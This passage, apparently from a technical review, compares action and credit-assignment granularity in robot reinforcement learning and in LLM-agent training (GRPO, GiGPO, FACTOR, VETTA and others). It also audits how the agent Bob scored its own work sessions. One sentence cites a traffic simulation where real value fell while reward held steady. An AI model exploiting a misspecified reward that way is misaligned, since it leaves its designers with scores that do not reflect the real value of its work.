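A robot joint can move by any amount within a range, so the designer also has to decide how many movements to offer. *Continuous Control with Coarse-to-fine Reinforcement Learning* (Seo, Uruç and James, 2024) introduced the Coarse-to-fine Q-Network (CQN), in which the agent chooses a movement in stages. With five intervals and three levels, it chooses one joint's movement as follows.

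1. It divides the full range from −1 to 1 into five intervals of width 0.4 and chooses the one with the highest Q-value, say 0.2 to 0.6.
2. It divides that interval into five of width 0.08 and chooses again, say 0.36 to 0.44.
3. It divides once more, into intervals of width 0.016. If it chooses 0.36 to 0.376, the joint moves by the midpoint, 0.368.

For each joint, the agent compares only 15 Q-values to choose one of 125 possible movements. It does this for all the joints in parallel, and at each level the network receives the choices made for every joint at the previous level. If the joints were not handled separately, five coarse movements for each of seven joints would already make 78,125 combinations.

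Seo and colleagues tested different divisions on four simulated manipulation tasks.

| Levels | Intervals per level | Possible movements per joint | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 8.8% |
| 1 | 17 | 17 | 30.7% |
| 1 | 65 | 65 | 51.2% |
| 1 | 256 | 256 | 39.5% |
| 2 | 5 | 25 | 55.8% |
| 3 | 5 | 125 | 77.5% |
| 3 | 17 | 4,913 | 65.5% |
| 4 | 5 | 625 | 72.8% |
| 6 | 5 | 15,625 | 37.8% |

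Both kinds of division have a best size. Using two levels of five slightly outperformed using a single level of 65, even though it allowed fewer than half as many movements, so choosing in stages seems to make learning easier as well as more precise. Seo and colleagues suspect that very fine levels interfere with the network's learning because all the levels share most of its parameters.

On 20 simulated tasks, CQN consistently outperformed two versions of a standard method that uses a separate network to choose actions. It also learned four tasks on a real robot arm within ten minutes of practice. The agents started with demonstrations, 100 per simulated task and 20 to 50 per real one, and their training rewarded imitation. Without the imitation objective, success on the four test tasks fell from 77.5% to 1.8%. This dependence makes sense because the Q-value of a wide interval reflects the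 movements the agent has tried inside it. If one precise movement works but those around it fail, the interval's Q-value can be low, and demonstrations show the agent where to look.

### Sequences of actions and growing sets

*Coarse-to-fine Q-Network with Action Sequence for Data-Efficient Robot Learning* (Seo and Abbeel, 2024) extends CQN from single movements to sequences. At every step, the agent zooms in on a new sequence of upcoming movements, estimating Q-values for each position in it. The agent then usually makes a movement that is a weighted average of what its recent predictions suggested for that moment, rather than carrying out one sequence as a fixed block. It can therefore still respond to new observations, unlike an agent in the middle of a multi-step action, though the averaging slows the response.

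The extended method beat the original CQN on most of 25 simulated household tasks for a humanoid robot, including several on which the other reinforcement learning methods never succeeded. Each task had 17 to 60 human demonstrations. Human demonstrations are noisy, and a sequence such as "reach for the plate" predicts later success better than a single small movement does. On 20 tabletop tasks with clean, computer-generated demonstrations, the two methods performed similarly on most tasks. The extended method did worse on two and better on some long ones, such as opening an oven.

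It did worse than the original when the actions were forces on the joints instead of positions. Seo and Abbeel suggest that a series of positions has a clearer meaning than a series of forces. Averaging the predictions helped the robot put a saucepan on a hob, which requires smooth movement, but hurt its performance when it had to reach a target quickly.

Growing Q-Networks, which Seyde and colleagues also proposed in 2024, change the resolution during training instead of within each decision. The agent starts with a few coarse actions, learns their values, and then gets progressively finer ones, so it has few values to estimate early on, when there is little data. According to Seo and colleagues, this makes optimization harder because the network must restrict its choices to the actions already available for part of the training. CQN avoids this by offering every level from the start.

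### When coarse control is enough

The required precision depends on how quickly reward falls as the action moves away from the best one. With five equal intervals from −1 to 1, the nearest midpoint is at most 0.2 from the ideal movement. If the loss is the square of the error, the maximum loss is 0.04, and using 25 intervals reduces it to 0.0016. That improvement is rarely worth the extra learning. But if a peg fits into a hole only when the movement is within 0.01 of the ideal, five or 25 intervals may fail completely, while 125 keep the error to at most 0.008.

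Fast switching can make up for coarse actions. Tallec and colleagues prove that when an agent mixes actions at random over very short steps, the system moves as if under their average effect. For example, a motor that can only run at full power forward or backward, and runs forward 70% of the time, averages a forward push of 40% of full power. This works when the effect is proportional to the push and the machine can withstand the switching. But it requires short steps, at which Q-values are hardest to tell apart.

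The value of a shorter step depends on how much the agent loses by reacting late. If something that requires a response happens at a random moment within a step of length h, the agent notices it h/2 late on average. With one such event every ten seconds and a loss of 1 per second of delay, a step of 0.1 seconds loses 0.005 per second and a step of 0.02 seconds loses 0.001. An agent that can't yet detect a difference of 0.004 per second has little to gain from the shorter step.

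A designer with a working agent can easily test this by making the agent hold each action for two steps, then four, and measuring real value each time. If real value doesn't change, a longer step is probably safe. If it drops, the agent may only need retraining at the slower pace, so the designer should retrain it before concluding that the task needs fast control. Measuring reward alone isn't enough, because finer control can reduce real value while reward stays about the same, as in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation.

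## Choosing what receives credit when training language-model agents

Language models also choose in sequence, but what counts as one choice is less obvious. A model writes text as a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word. When it works as an agent, it writes a response containing an action such as a search or a click, software carries out the action, and the model reads the result before writing again. One such round is called a turn. The reward often comes only at the end, for example 1 if the model completed the task and 0 if it didn't. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much of that reward is due to each earlier choice.

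### Tokens, turns and whole attempts

The designer can define an action in three ways.

- *A token.* The state is the prompt plus all the text so far, and the action is the next token.
- *A turn.* The state is the conversation so far and whatever the agent can observe of its surroundings, and the action is a complete response. Like a multi-step action in a control task, it bundles many small choices into one.
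- *A whole response or attempt.* The state is the task, and the action is everything the model does until the reward arrives. This turns training into a contextual bandit in which every possible attempt is an option.

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, says that reasoning responses typically run from about 500 to more than 30,000 tokens, and agents' attempts from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt, with a single reward at the end of each attempt.

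When each action is a whole attempt, the reward can show that one attempt went better than another, but not which part was responsible. Dividing the attempt into turns or tokens adds no information by itself, because without discounting the same final reward follows every token. To find out whether a choice helped, training has to compare attempts in which the agent faced the same situation but chose differently. Such comparisons are rare at the level of tokens. Eight attempts at a task start from the same prompt, but their wording soon differs, and after that no two share the same preceding text. Comparisons are more common at the level of turns, because two differently worded responses can lead to the same web page. A value network, which learns to predict the final reward from the text so far, can also estimate whether a choice helped when there is no matching attempt, by generalizing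 from similar situations, but its predictions may be wrong.

### The group-relative advantage

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method from 2024, gives credit to whole attempts. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

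Suppose six of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1, and two fail, with a reward of 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433. Each success gets 0.25/0.433 ≈ +0.58 and each failure gets −0.75/0.433 ≈ −1.73. (Software that uses n − 1 in the standard deviation gives +0.54 and −1.62.) Training makes every token in a successful attempt more likely and every token in a failed one less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

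If a successful attempt includes a wasted turn, such as opening the wrong drawer, that turn gets the same +0.58 credit as the useful ones. Good turns in a failed attempt get −1.73. Much of this error is noise that cancels out over many attempts. A turn with no effect on the outcome is equally common in successes and failures, so its average credit is 0.75 × 0.58 − 0.25 × 1.73 ≈ 0. Even after the noise cancels out, training does not discourage the wasted turn.

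If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This happens often when a model is very good or very bad at a task. At a success rate of 95%, about two-thirds of groups contain only successes.

### Comparing attempts that pass through the same state

The most direct way to judge a turn is to return to the state before it and try alternatives, but this takes far more interaction. Four extra continuations from every turn of a 50-turn attempt would make 200 continuations, on average about half as long as the attempt, so the agent would need about 100 times as much interaction. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, which instead uses comparisons that arise by chance. Attempts at the same task often pass through the same state, and one attempt may return to it several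 times.

1. The model makes eight attempts from the same starting state, and each gets an advantage as in GRPO.
2. The software finds the states that occur more than once and collects the actions the model took in each.
3. Each action gets a return, which is the reward that followed it, discounted for every step of delay.
4. The action's step-level advantage is its return minus the average return of all the actions taken in that state. One version also divides by the standard deviation.
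5. Training adds this to the attempt's advantage and gives the sum to every token in the response.

In an example from the paper, two attempts visit the same page of search results. One opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right item and buys it. The other goes to the next page and never finds the product. The purchase comes one step after opening the right item and earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, the returns are 0.95 for opening the right item, 0.86 for opening the wrong item and 0 for going to the next page. Their average is 0.60, so the step-level advantages are +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. The order is correct, but opening the wrong item still gets positive credit because the model recovered from it. If every visit to the page had ended in a purchase, opening the wrong item would have been below average.

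Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on two simulated tasks, with three runs for each setting. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores through text commands. Replacing GRPO with the version of GiGPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation raised the success rate from 72.8% to 86.1% for the smaller model and from 77.6% to 90.2% for the larger one. In WebShop, where the agent shops on a simulated site, the same change raised the success rate from 56.8% to 67.4% for the smaller model and from 66.1% to 75.2% for the larger one. Removing either the attempt-level or the step-level advantage lowered success substantially. GiGPO's extra calculations took about half a second of each six-minute iteration.

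These gains may not come entirely from finer credit. Unlike GRPO, GiGPO discounts the returns in its step-level comparisons, which favors quick solutions, and adds two advantages together, which can make the updates larger.

*The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that GiGPO also needs a rule for deciding when two states are the same. GiGPO learns only what GRPO would if the rule is so strict that no state recurs, and it groups together states with different values if the rule is too loose. For example, an agent in front of a closed fridge may or may not have already washed the apple it has to put inside, and the current observation may not show which.

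A text log can even leave it unclear whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an abstract case. To illustrate it, suppose a website has two versions, and the log doesn't record which one the agent saw. The agent always pressed the left button on one version and the right button on the other, and always succeeded. The log would be the same whether the left button works on both versions and the right on only one, or the reverse. Restoring the actual state and trying each button, with the same policy afterward, gives an unbiased comparison.

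### Adapting the mix of coarse and fine credit

GiGPO combines attempt-level and step-level credit using fixed weights. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which relies more on step-level credit when a response is surprising.

1. For each response, the software averages the negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. Less likely text gets a higher number.
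2. It divides this number by the average for the attempt to get a score c, so a typical response has c = 1.
3. The step-level weight is λ = 0.5 + 0.25c, up to a maximum of 1.
4. The final credit is (1 − λ) × the attempt-level advantage + λ × the step-level advantage.

Suppose a wasted turn in a successful attempt has an attempt-level advantage of +0.58 and a step-level advantage of −1. If the response is typical, λ is 0.75 and the final credit is −0.61. A predictable response with c = 0.4 gets −0.37, and a very surprising one with c = 2 gets −1. Surprising responses get more step-level weight because surprising text may mean the model was choosing between different actions. If those actions differ in value, attempt-level credit hides more, and the step-level estimate is worth its extra noise.

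GACA reached 96.9% on ALFWorld and 81.0% on WebShop with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 98.2% and 83.6% with the 7-billion-parameter one. The paper took its GRPO and GiGPO scores from earlier publications. The smaller model trained on ALFWorld for 300 updates, compared with 150 for GiGPO, and its 96.9% comes from the best checkpoint. After 150 updates, its success rate was 92.2%.

The paper's own control runs on ALFWorld are more informative because they use the same code and the same two advantages and change only the weights.

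| Weight on step-level credit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (attempt-level only) | 85.94% |
| 0.25 | 91.20% |
| 0.5 | 93.05% |
| 0.75 | 92.41% |
| 1 (step-level only) | 84.60% |
| GACA's adaptive weights | 96.88% |
| Adaptive weights with the scores shuffled within each attempt | 88.54% |

All three fixed mixtures did clearly better than either kind of credit alone. The evidence for adapting the weights is weaker, because each row comes from one training run and three evaluations of the same model at update 150 ranged from 89.1% to 97.7%.

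A further test casts doubt on the explanation. The researchers compared more and less surprising steps from the same attempts and sampled new responses at each. Two samples led to different actions 18% of the time at the more surprising steps and 10% at the others. But the actions' values did not clearly vary more at the surprising steps, and the estimated variation was slightly lower there. The score seems to identify steps where the model is undecided, which aren't necessarily the steps where its choice matters.

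### Dividing an action's credit among its tokens

*How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces FACTOR, a method that first decides how much credit each action deserves and then divides it among the action's tokens.

1. The software restores up to two states from each attempt and lets the model continue four times from each. A small value network learns to predict the results.
2. An action's credit is its immediate reward, plus the predicted value after it, minus the predicted value before it.
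3. A copy of the model reads what happened after the action and then rates the action's tokens. If the action's credit is positive, tokens that look more likely in hindsight get a larger share. If it is negative, tokens that look less likely get more of the blame.
4. The token multipliers average 1 within each action, and training averages over an action's tokens before averaging over actions. A long action therefore counts no more than a short one with the same credit.

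Suppose the group's average reward is 0.75, and the predicted value also starts at 0.75. It falls to 0.5 after the first action and rises to 0.9 after the second, and the third action succeeds and receives a reward of 1. The three actions get −0.25, +0.4 and +0.1, which add up to 0.25, the amount by which the attempt beat the average. Changing the two intermediate predictions would change how the credit is split between actions, but not the total. If the second action has four tokens with multipliers of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, they get +0.2, +0.2, +0.4 and +0.8, which still average +0.4.

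The main comparison is with SERL, an earlier method that also weights tokens by hindsight but lets the weights change an action's total credit. The table gives success rates for a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs. ScienceWorld is a set of simulated science tasks.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.4% | 64.3% | 35.5% |
| SERL with equal token weights | 88.7% | 78.8% | 42.6% |
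| SERL | 89.8% | 80.0% | 44.7% |
| SERL with as much computing time as FACTOR | 90.4% | 80.6% | 45.3% |
| FACTOR | 92.0% | 82.4% | 48.9% |
| FACTOR with equal credit for every action | 89.9% | 80.5% | 45.4% |
| FACTOR with equal credit for every token | 92.2% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

FACTOR beat SERL in all nine pairs of runs, and also did better with a larger Qwen model and with a Llama model. Credit for individual actions accounts for more of the gain than credit for tokens, which made no real difference on ALFWorld. Neither kind of credit explains most of the large gap between GRPO and FACTOR, since SERL with equal token weights already closes most of it. That part of the gap probably comes from an extra training objective that teaches the model to imitate a copy of itself that sees the outcome.

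FACTOR needs 3.5 times as much interaction with the environment as SERL and takes 1.25 times as long. In a single-run test of different budgets, one continuation from one state gave an average gain of 1.3 percentage points for 1.4 times the interaction. The default budget gave an average gain of 2.9 points, and doubling the number of restored states added only another 0.2 points.

### Combining turn and token estimates

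A value network can also estimate credit at both levels without restoring states or matching them. In the method of Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, the network makes one kind of prediction before each response and another before each token. The two sets of predictions produce separate advantages, which VETTA combines:

token's credit = turn advantage + α × (token advantage − average token advantage in the response)

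Because of the subtraction, the turn advantage alone sets a response's average credit. In one ALFWorld attempt, the turn in which the agent picked up a book had an advantage of 2.35. The word "take" got 0.18 more credit than that, and "from" got 0.70 less.

The token part doesn't measure what each token contributed. With the settings Chen and colleagues use and a reward only at the end, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the value predicted before that token. The final reward is the same for every token in the response, so subtracting the average advantage removes it and leaves only differences between predictions. If the predictions before three tokens are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, their token parts are +0.1, +0.1 and −0.2. The first two tokens get the same credit, even though the predicted value rose by 0.3 after the second and didn't change after the first.

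With the 7-billion-parameter model, VETTA succeeded on 95.5% of ALFWorld tasks and 52.2% of ScienceWorld tasks, against 94.3% and 50.7% for a baseline that uses turns alone. It reached 76.0% on WebShop, against 74.8% for a baseline that uses tokens alone. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, VETTA scored 84.9% with a smaller model that reads images and a reward only at the end, against 78.1% for turns alone.

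Chen and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop with different kinds of credit, setting α = 3 when they combined them. The value network learned to predict values either at both levels or only at the level in use.

| Credit given to the model | Value network trained on both levels | Value network trained on one level |
|---|---|---|
| Token only | 67.4% | 44.8% |
| Turn only | 59.8% | 68.0% |
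| Turn plus token, without subtracting the average | 55.0% | – |
| Turn plus token, as in VETTA | 72.8% | – |

Token credit does better than turn credit in one column and much worse in the other, so the result depends as much on how the value network learns as on whether tokens or turns receive credit. The best α also varies by task. Raising α from 1 to 3 lowered the success rate on ALFWorld from 91.9% to 79.8% but increased it on WebShop from 59.7% to 73.8%.

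### The case for coarser units

Finer credit requires more estimates from the same evidence, and some researchers favor coarser units for stability. One of their arguments concerns how the model is updated rather than how credit is assigned. Training often takes several steps on the same batch of attempts, and after the first step the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the text. GRPO corrects for this much as inverse propensity scoring does, weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. GRPO also clips the ratio, so that once it leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, moving the token's probability further in the favored direction no longer improves the training objective.

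*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced GSPO, which replaces the token ratios with their geometric mean and clips the whole response at once:

s = (ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T)^(1/T)

Here ρ₁ to ρ_T are the ratios of the response's T tokens. Suppose one token in a 100-token response becomes ten times as likely and the others don't change. If the attempt failed, clipping doesn't limit this ratio, and GRPO gives the token ten times the usual weight. GSPO gives every token 10^(1/100), or about 1.02, times the usual weight.

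Such jumps are common in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some parts of the network for each token, because an update can change which parts a token activates. The GSPO paper found that GRPO could fail to converge on these models unless the software recorded and reused the original parts, which takes extra memory and communication. GSPO trains them without this workaround. *Rethinking GSPO* (2025) explains that the geometric mean stays stable even if a tenth of the tokens switch parts. *ACLArena* (2026) uses GSPO for all its agent training because unstable token ratios can build up over long attempts.

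This isn't evidence for coarser credit, however, because GRPO already gives every token in a response the same advantage, and GSPO changes only the ratio and the clipping. As *HISPO* (2026) notes, GSPO still doesn't distinguish between parts of a response. The ratios can also be averaged without using a coarser unit. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes a related method, GMPO, that uses a geometric mean but keeps a separate ratio for each token. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested GSPO on a mixture-of-experts model with and without the response-level ratio as a weight. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that GSPO's effect comes mostly from the clipping.

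Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SeeUPO*, argue on theoretical grounds for working turn by turn. GRPO compares every choice with the average result from the start of the task. Suppose that average is 0.75, but the agent has reached a state from which it succeeds 95% of the time. Before the division by the standard deviation, actions there get +0.2 on average, even if all of them are equally good. This doesn't affect a plain update, because the probabilities of all the actions can't rise together and the extra pushes cancel. Clipping can stop the pushes from cancelling, and GRPO then loses the guarantee that each update improves the policy. According to their analysis, GSPO has such a guarantee only for single-turn tasks and only without the division by the standard deviation.

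Hu and colleagues' own method treats each turn as the decision of a separate agent, and all the agents share the final reward. It updates the last turn first and works backward. If the update makes an attempt's last response 1.2 times as likely, the attempt counts 1.2 times as much when the method updates the turn before. Each earlier turn therefore gets credit for how well the improved later turns would do after it. They prove that this converges to the best policy, but the proof assumes a separate policy for each turn. In practice all turns share one network, so an update to the first turn also changes the last. Hu and colleagues argue that a large model can still behave differently from turn to turn, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

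On two benchmarks of tool use, AppWorld and BFCL v4, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 60.8% with SeeUPO, 42.4% with GRPO and 39.3% with GSPO. SeeUPO's training steps took about 1.5 times as long. SeeUPO updates the turns from last to first. On AppWorld, reversing that order lowered success from 63.6% to 56.1%, and a random order lowered it to 33.3%.

Neither the guarantee nor the coarser unit fully explains these results. Removing SeeUPO's normalization of advantages across the batch, which the theory doesn't require, lowered success on AppWorld to 39.9%. Normalizing within each group, which breaks the guarantee, gave 62.4%. GSPO did worse than GRPO on AppWorld with both models tested, although GSPO also uses whole responses. That comparison may be unfair to GSPO because Hu and colleagues gave every method a clipping range of 0.2, hundreds of times wider than the 0.0003 to 0.001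 that *Rethinking GSPO* suggests. Their version of GSPO may therefore have clipped almost nothing.

### How well the experiments isolate the unit

Scores from different papers are a poor basis for comparing methods, because the same method can score very differently in different setups. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* quotes two ALFWorld scores for GiGPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 86.7% and 93.3%. The higher score comes from a later framework that showed the model four steps of history. The 6.6-point difference is three times FACTOR's gain over SERL on the same benchmark.

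The error bars for GACA's ALFWorld scores and for VETTA can also mislead, because they come from running one trained model several times and leave out differences between training runs. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, three runs of SERL on ALFWorld scored between 88.5% and 90.6%, so a gap of one or two points between single runs means little.

The most reliable comparisons keep the code and training budget fixed and change only how credit is assigned. Those for GiGPO, GACA and FACTOR all support giving each turn its own credit. The evidence for dividing credit within a turn is weaker, since FACTOR's token shares helped on only two of three tasks and the best weight for VETTA's token part differed between ALFWorld and WebShop. Step-level credit can also lower performance. When Chen and colleagues ran Sokoban with small rewards along the way, GiGPO solved 47.7% of the puzzles and GRPO solved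 60.9%. With a reward only at the end, GiGPO solved 63.8% and GRPO solved 28.7%.

All these tests of finer credit assignment used simulated environments and models with at most 14 billion parameters. The results may not carry over to the much larger models that companies now deploy as agents.

### Choosing a unit

For a single response of moderate length, giving credit to the response as a whole is a reasonable starting point. For tasks with many turns, the designer can run a few groups of attempts and count how many steps share a state with another step. When most do, as with 96% of steps for GACA's trained ALFWorld agent, comparisons like GiGPO's take almost no extra computation. Exact matches may be rare on changing web pages or in open-ended conversation. Before loosening the matching rule, the designer should, if possible, restore some of the states that the looser rule would group together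 and check that the agent succeeds about equally often from each.

Noise limits what these comparisons can show. If one action leads to success 80% of the time and another 60%, it takes about 40 attempts with each from the same state before the difference is twice its standard error. If the rates are 90% and 10%, a few attempts with each are enough. A group of eight attempts can therefore reveal a decisive mistake but not a small improvement, although training also averages over many tasks. This is a good reason to keep some attempt-level credit, which all the better results in GACA's table include.

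If states rarely recur but a simulator or code sandbox can restore them, a few extra continuations are worth trying. FACTOR's results suggest starting with one or two per attempt and adding more only if success keeps rising. On a live website, the agent usually can't return to an earlier state, so the remaining option is a value network. The network need not take much compute. VETTA's kept only two of the original model's 28 layers and took about 4% of training time, and the agents did no worse than with all 28.

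It is best to get turn-level credit working before trying token-level credit, which the designer should then test against equal shares for every token. The test should measure what matters to the designer, because the best unit of credit can depend on the measure. In the WebShop comparison, token credit alone gave the highest average task score, 84.9 against 83.6 for the full VETTA method, but the full method completed more purchases exactly as instructed, 72.8% against 67.4%.

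## Finding out whether a running agent is learning value

A designer can check a running agent's estimates, choices and rewards against one another. An unusually well-described example is Bob, an autonomous AI agent built on gptme (software for running language models as agents). Bob works in dozens of sessions a day, and in 2026 it used Thompson sampling to choose a category of work for each one, such as code, infrastructure, content or strategic planning.

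The evidence is a single first-hand account, taken from the agent's own blog and the project's notes, and some of the figures disagree. The blog post *Do Behavioral Lessons Actually Help?* (Bob, 2026) describes a holdout experiment on the agent's written guidelines, but there is no controlled trial of how the agent chooses its work.

### When nearly every session counts as a success

In *When Your Bandit Stops Exploring* (3 March 2026), Bob reported that five of the six categories had estimated success rates between 0.89 and 0.97. A session counted as a success if it produced any output, and about 85% of sessions did.

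| Category | Belief | Estimated success | Chance of the highest draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Beta(37.3, 1.0) | 0.97 | 43% |
| Infrastructure | Beta(16.4, 1.0) | 0.94 | 19% |
| Code | Beta(15.7, 1.0) | 0.94 | 18% |
| Strategic | Beta(9.0, 1.0) | 0.90 | 10% |
| Content | Beta(8.1, 1.0) | 0.89 | 9% |
| Cross-repo | Beta(4.5, 2.8) | 0.62 | under 0.1% |

The last column is calculated from the beliefs. When every belief has the form Beta(α, 1), an option's chance of the highest draw is its α divided by the sum of all the α values. Cross-repo work, meaning contributions to other projects' code, barely affects the sum and would have had the highest draw about once in 2,900 rounds. When nearly every session succeeds, α mainly reflects the number of past sessions, so the agent mostly repeats whatever it has done most often. Triage led because it had more recorded successes, which are weak evidence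 of what a triage session was worth. The actual choices also depended on other rules, such as task priority, according to *Anatomy of an Autonomous Agent's Learning Pipeline* (Bob, 2026), so the real shares probably differed.

The loose definition of success doesn't fully explain these beliefs. The top five categories have about 81 successes and no failures, but at an 85% success rate they should also have about 14 failures. A post from the next day, *When Your Agent's Brain Goes Flat* (Bob, 2026), suggests a possible reason. The software filed sessions that seemed to have no output under a separate label, so they may not have counted against any category.

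Bob replaced the all-or-nothing reward with a score from 0 to 1. An unproductive session got 0. A productive one started at 0.3 with no listed results, 0.5 with one, 0.7 with two or three, and 0.9 or more with at least four. The software then searched the session's journal for signs of trouble and deducted 0.08 for each obstacle (up to 0.25 in total), 0.12 for an interruption, 0.10 for a mistake and 0.08 for unfinished work. A session with two results, one obstacle and some unfinished work scored 0.7 − 0.08 − 0.08 = 0.54.

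To test the new reward, Bob replayed 737 past sessions, recalculating each reward and rebuilding the beliefs from the new values. The estimates now ranged from 0.33 for code to 0.53 for content, with cross-repo work second highest at 0.50. The replay also revealed that the live system had never passed the list of results to the grader, so every productive session had still started at 0.3.

A more detailed reward doesn't help if the options are poorly chosen. gptme's *Thompson Sampling for Work Category Optimization* warns against using a bandit to choose among session modes, such as autonomous work, monitoring and email. The autonomous mode predictably always wins, so the agent learns nothing useful. The estimates would be far apart, but the agent needs all of these modes, and when to run each is a scheduling decision.

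### How many sessions a comparison needs

A standard formula gives the number of trials per option needed to tell two success rates apart:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. Such a test detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time, and when there is no difference, it still reports one 5% of the time.

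Distinguishing the estimates for code (0.94) and triage (0.97) takes about 745 trials per option, but Bob's beliefs about them rested on about 15 and 36 sessions. Distinguishing the lowest and highest estimates in the replay (0.33 and 0.53) takes about 92 trials per option.

Counting any output as a success makes the categories hard to tell apart because it leaves only small gaps between their success rates. Bob blames the high success rate itself, but a gap of 0.03 is easier to detect near 0.95 than in the middle of the scale, where telling 0.50 from 0.53 takes about 4,350 trials per option.

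The formula assumes rewards of 0 or 1, and graded scores usually vary less. If scores within each category have a standard deviation of 0.2, 16 sessions per category can detect a gap of 0.20, but detecting a gap of 0.03 takes about 700. The replay had 66 content sessions and 231 code sessions, so content's lead over code is unlikely to be chance. Content's lead over cross-repo work could easily be due to chance.

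### Credit that belongs to the category

Bob also uses a bandit to judge more than 160 short guidelines, called lessons, such as "run tests before committing". The software adds a lesson to a session when its keywords match, and each lesson present gets credit for the session's reward. In *Not All Sessions Are Equal*, Bob (2026) reported on 1 April that this favored lessons that tend to appear in high-scoring categories of session. Strategic sessions averaged 0.567 and triage sessions 0.328.

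Suppose two lessons have no effect on any session. One appears in strategic sessions 80% of the time and in triage 20% of the time, while the other does the reverse. Their average rewards would be 0.52 and 0.38, so the first would look much better. In *Adaptivity and Confounding in Multi-Armed Bandit Experiments*, Qin and Russo (2022) warn that any bandit method that ignores a changing context runs this risk.

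Bob's fix subtracts the category's average from the reward and adds back the overall average:

adjusted reward = reward − category average + 0.373

A score of 0.45 becomes 0.47 in a code session, where the average is 0.353, but it becomes 0.256 in a strategic session. The two useless lessons now both average 0.373. Group-relative advantages similarly compare each attempt with the average for the same task.

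Subtracting a category's average can hide the benefit of a common lesson, because the lesson also raises that average. If a lesson adds 0.10 and appears in 90% of a category's sessions, those sessions average only 0.01 above the category's average. The subtraction also can't correct for differences between sessions in the same category. Bob (2026), in *Why Your Recovery Lessons Look Harmful*, notes that some lessons appear only when a session is already going wrong, which can make them look harmful.

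A later analysis, *23 Harmful Lessons. Actually 2* (Bob, 2026), attributed 21 of 23 apparently harmful lessons to such distortions or to leftover records of deleted lessons. One of the remaining two, about checking web pages in a browser, had ranked first among helpful lessons in an earlier analysis, *Do Your Agent's Lessons Actually Help?*. The later analysis classified only lessons that looked harmful, so the same distortions may also explain why some lessons look helpful.

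The same fix would prevent the agent from learning which categories are more valuable. If the software subtracts each category's average and adds 0.373, every category averages 0.373. Triage and strategic sessions would then score the same on average, however much their real value differed, and more data would only make the agent more certain that they were equal.

After switching to graded rewards, the software scored each session relative to others in its category. Bob found that after 769 observations, the estimates for all six categories were between 0.48 and 0.50, so the agent was choosing almost at random. When the software went back to raw rewards, the estimates ranged from 0.298 to 0.429.

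It is safe to subtract the average for circumstances settled before the choice, but not the average for the chosen option. The category is settled before the software adds lessons, so subtracting its average helps to judge the lessons. But when the agent is choosing the category, it needs to learn that average.

### Why content work went from first to last

Content work ranked first in the 3 March replay and last among the six categories listed on 1 April. Bob published several other sets of averages between those dates. *When Your Best Metric Lies* (Bob, 2026) replayed the latest 200 sessions, and *Garbage In, Wrong Decisions Out* (Bob, 2026) regraded 1,851 sessions after repairing the grader. The table shows the four categories that appear most often.

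| Source of the averages | Code | Content | Infrastructure | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 737 sessions | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 4 March, 767 sessions | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 5 March, latest 200 sessions | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 5 March, repaired grader | – | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 1 April | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.57 |

Every pair of these categories switches order in at least one row. The grader accounts for some of these changes. Before it was repaired, it recognized results only if they were numbered in the journal, and it treated words like "timeout" in a blog post as signs that the session itself had gone badly. The repair raised the average for infrastructure from 0.090 to 0.563 and for content from 0.196 to 0.549.

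By the end of March, the measure had changed to a language model's grade of each session's record (Bob, 2026, *When Your Reinforcement Signal Lies*). If that grading failed, the software graded the pattern of tool use, and if that failed too, the session got 0.1. Two sessions that had submitted real code changes got 0.1 this way.

The April average for content also came from only 49 sessions. If their scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.26 to 0.37, which includes the averages for triage and code. Content may therefore not have been the worst category, although it clearly scored below strategic work. Eight days later, *When Your Quality Predictor Is Confidently Wrong* (Bob, 2026) reported that content was the second-best category in 1,296 recent sessions.

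The published averages can't show whether content work became less valuable between March and April, because the work, the grader and the sample all changed. To isolate the grader's effect, Bob would have to apply both graders to the same sessions. Bob later acknowledged in *How Bob's Lessons Self-Correct* (2026) that comparisons between different grading methods are not robust. Even a stable ranking under one grader would show only what that grader scores highly.

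### An audit in six steps

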